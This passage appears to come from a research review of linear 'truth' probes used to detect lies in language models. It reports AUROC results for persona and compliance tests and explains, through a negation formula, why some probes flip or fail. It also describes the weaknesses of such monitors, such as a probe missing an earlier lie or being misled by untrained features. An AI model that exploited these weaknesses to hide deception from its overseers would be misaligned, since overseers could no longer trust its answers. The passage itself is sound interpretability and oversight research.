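Von Klinski and colleagues, including Bürger, later tested the kind of probe that the two-direction account recommends. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the stricter version of the test, they placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart.

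One of the probes they tested had been trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. They also used a compliance test to measure whether this probe's output tracked truth or obedience to instructions. The model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

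The table shows the AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B as they modified the probe:

| Probe | Personas, same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|
| Original, read at the end of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the token that ends the assistant's turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Also trained in a chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Also trained on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.975 | 1.000 |

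The original probe was trained on both affirmative and negated statements, but on the compliance test it ranked wrong answers that followed the instruction above correct answers that broke it 93% of the time. Most of the improvement on personas came from reading activations at a different token. That change did little for compliance, which improved only when the training data included questions where the correct answer broke an instruction.

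The same training data can also give very different results in another model. In Gemma 4 31B, the chat-format probe in the third row clearly flipped on personas with the same prompt, with an AUROC of 0.215. The new probe, which was also trained on statements about chemical elements, scored 0.988.

### Negation as one case

The formula for negation can also describe compliance if we replace t_P with t_K, a signal for whether the answer follows the instruction. When true answers always follow the instruction in training, the probe learns t_G + t_K. On the compliance test, true and false answers separate along t_G − t_K, so a difference-of-means probe flips if t_K is longer than t_G. Adding training questions that instruct the model to answer wrongly corrects for t_K in the same way that adding neg_cities corrects for t_P.

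Training on both polarities therefore removes one feature whose relationship with truth can reverse. It doesn't remove others, such as the user's expectations and possibly the language of the text, unless the training data also vary them.

Probes can also fail without a signal that reverses under negation. A probe that reads the last token may miss a lie told earlier in a conversation because too little information remains there. Claims about an invented city need a third category besides true and false.

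### Does varied training find a shared direction?

The hopeful view is that a general truth direction exists and that researchers can isolate it with varied enough data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on more than 40 datasets. Adding more kinds of data improved its performance significantly, including on new tasks, while adding more examples mattered less. This would make sense if each new dataset cancels features that the earlier ones left in place.

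*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that, in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple affirmative and negated statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on answers to exam and trivia questions. On the exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on those questions. This would be hard to explain if the probes had learned only the quirks of short factual statements.

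The practical gain was modest. The model answered 55.3% of trivia questions correctly, and 64.1% of the answers that one of these probes accepted were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all answers, keeping about 93% of the correct ones but rejecting only about 35% of the wrong ones.

A more sceptical view is that the truth signal itself is fragile. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered text, so the probes didn't have to transfer from the original wording. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC on simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less predictable to the model. It also fell on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

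If the signal is weak in unusual text, more varied training can't fully repair the probe. But automatic changes can also damage a statement's meaning. For example, a typo in a city's name may leave the model unsure which city it is. Poulis and colleagues found another limit in statements that required the model to count several cities or do arithmetic, where truth directions emerged later and generalised less well.

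Even if a shared direction exists, researchers can only vary the features they have thought of, and a probe may still be misled by others. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe that reads a model's activations while the model answers the question "Did you lie?". In Gemma 4 31B, the probe scored at least 0.99 on their tests for compliance, likelihood and a persona's beliefs, but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt. Something other than those three features must have misled it.

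Researchers could estimate this risk by holding one known feature constant in training and varying it in the test. For example, they could train a probe on data that vary in polarity, language and the user's expectations but not in compliance, then test it on data that vary in compliance. Repeating this for each feature would show whether varied training data protect a probe against changes it wasn't trained on.
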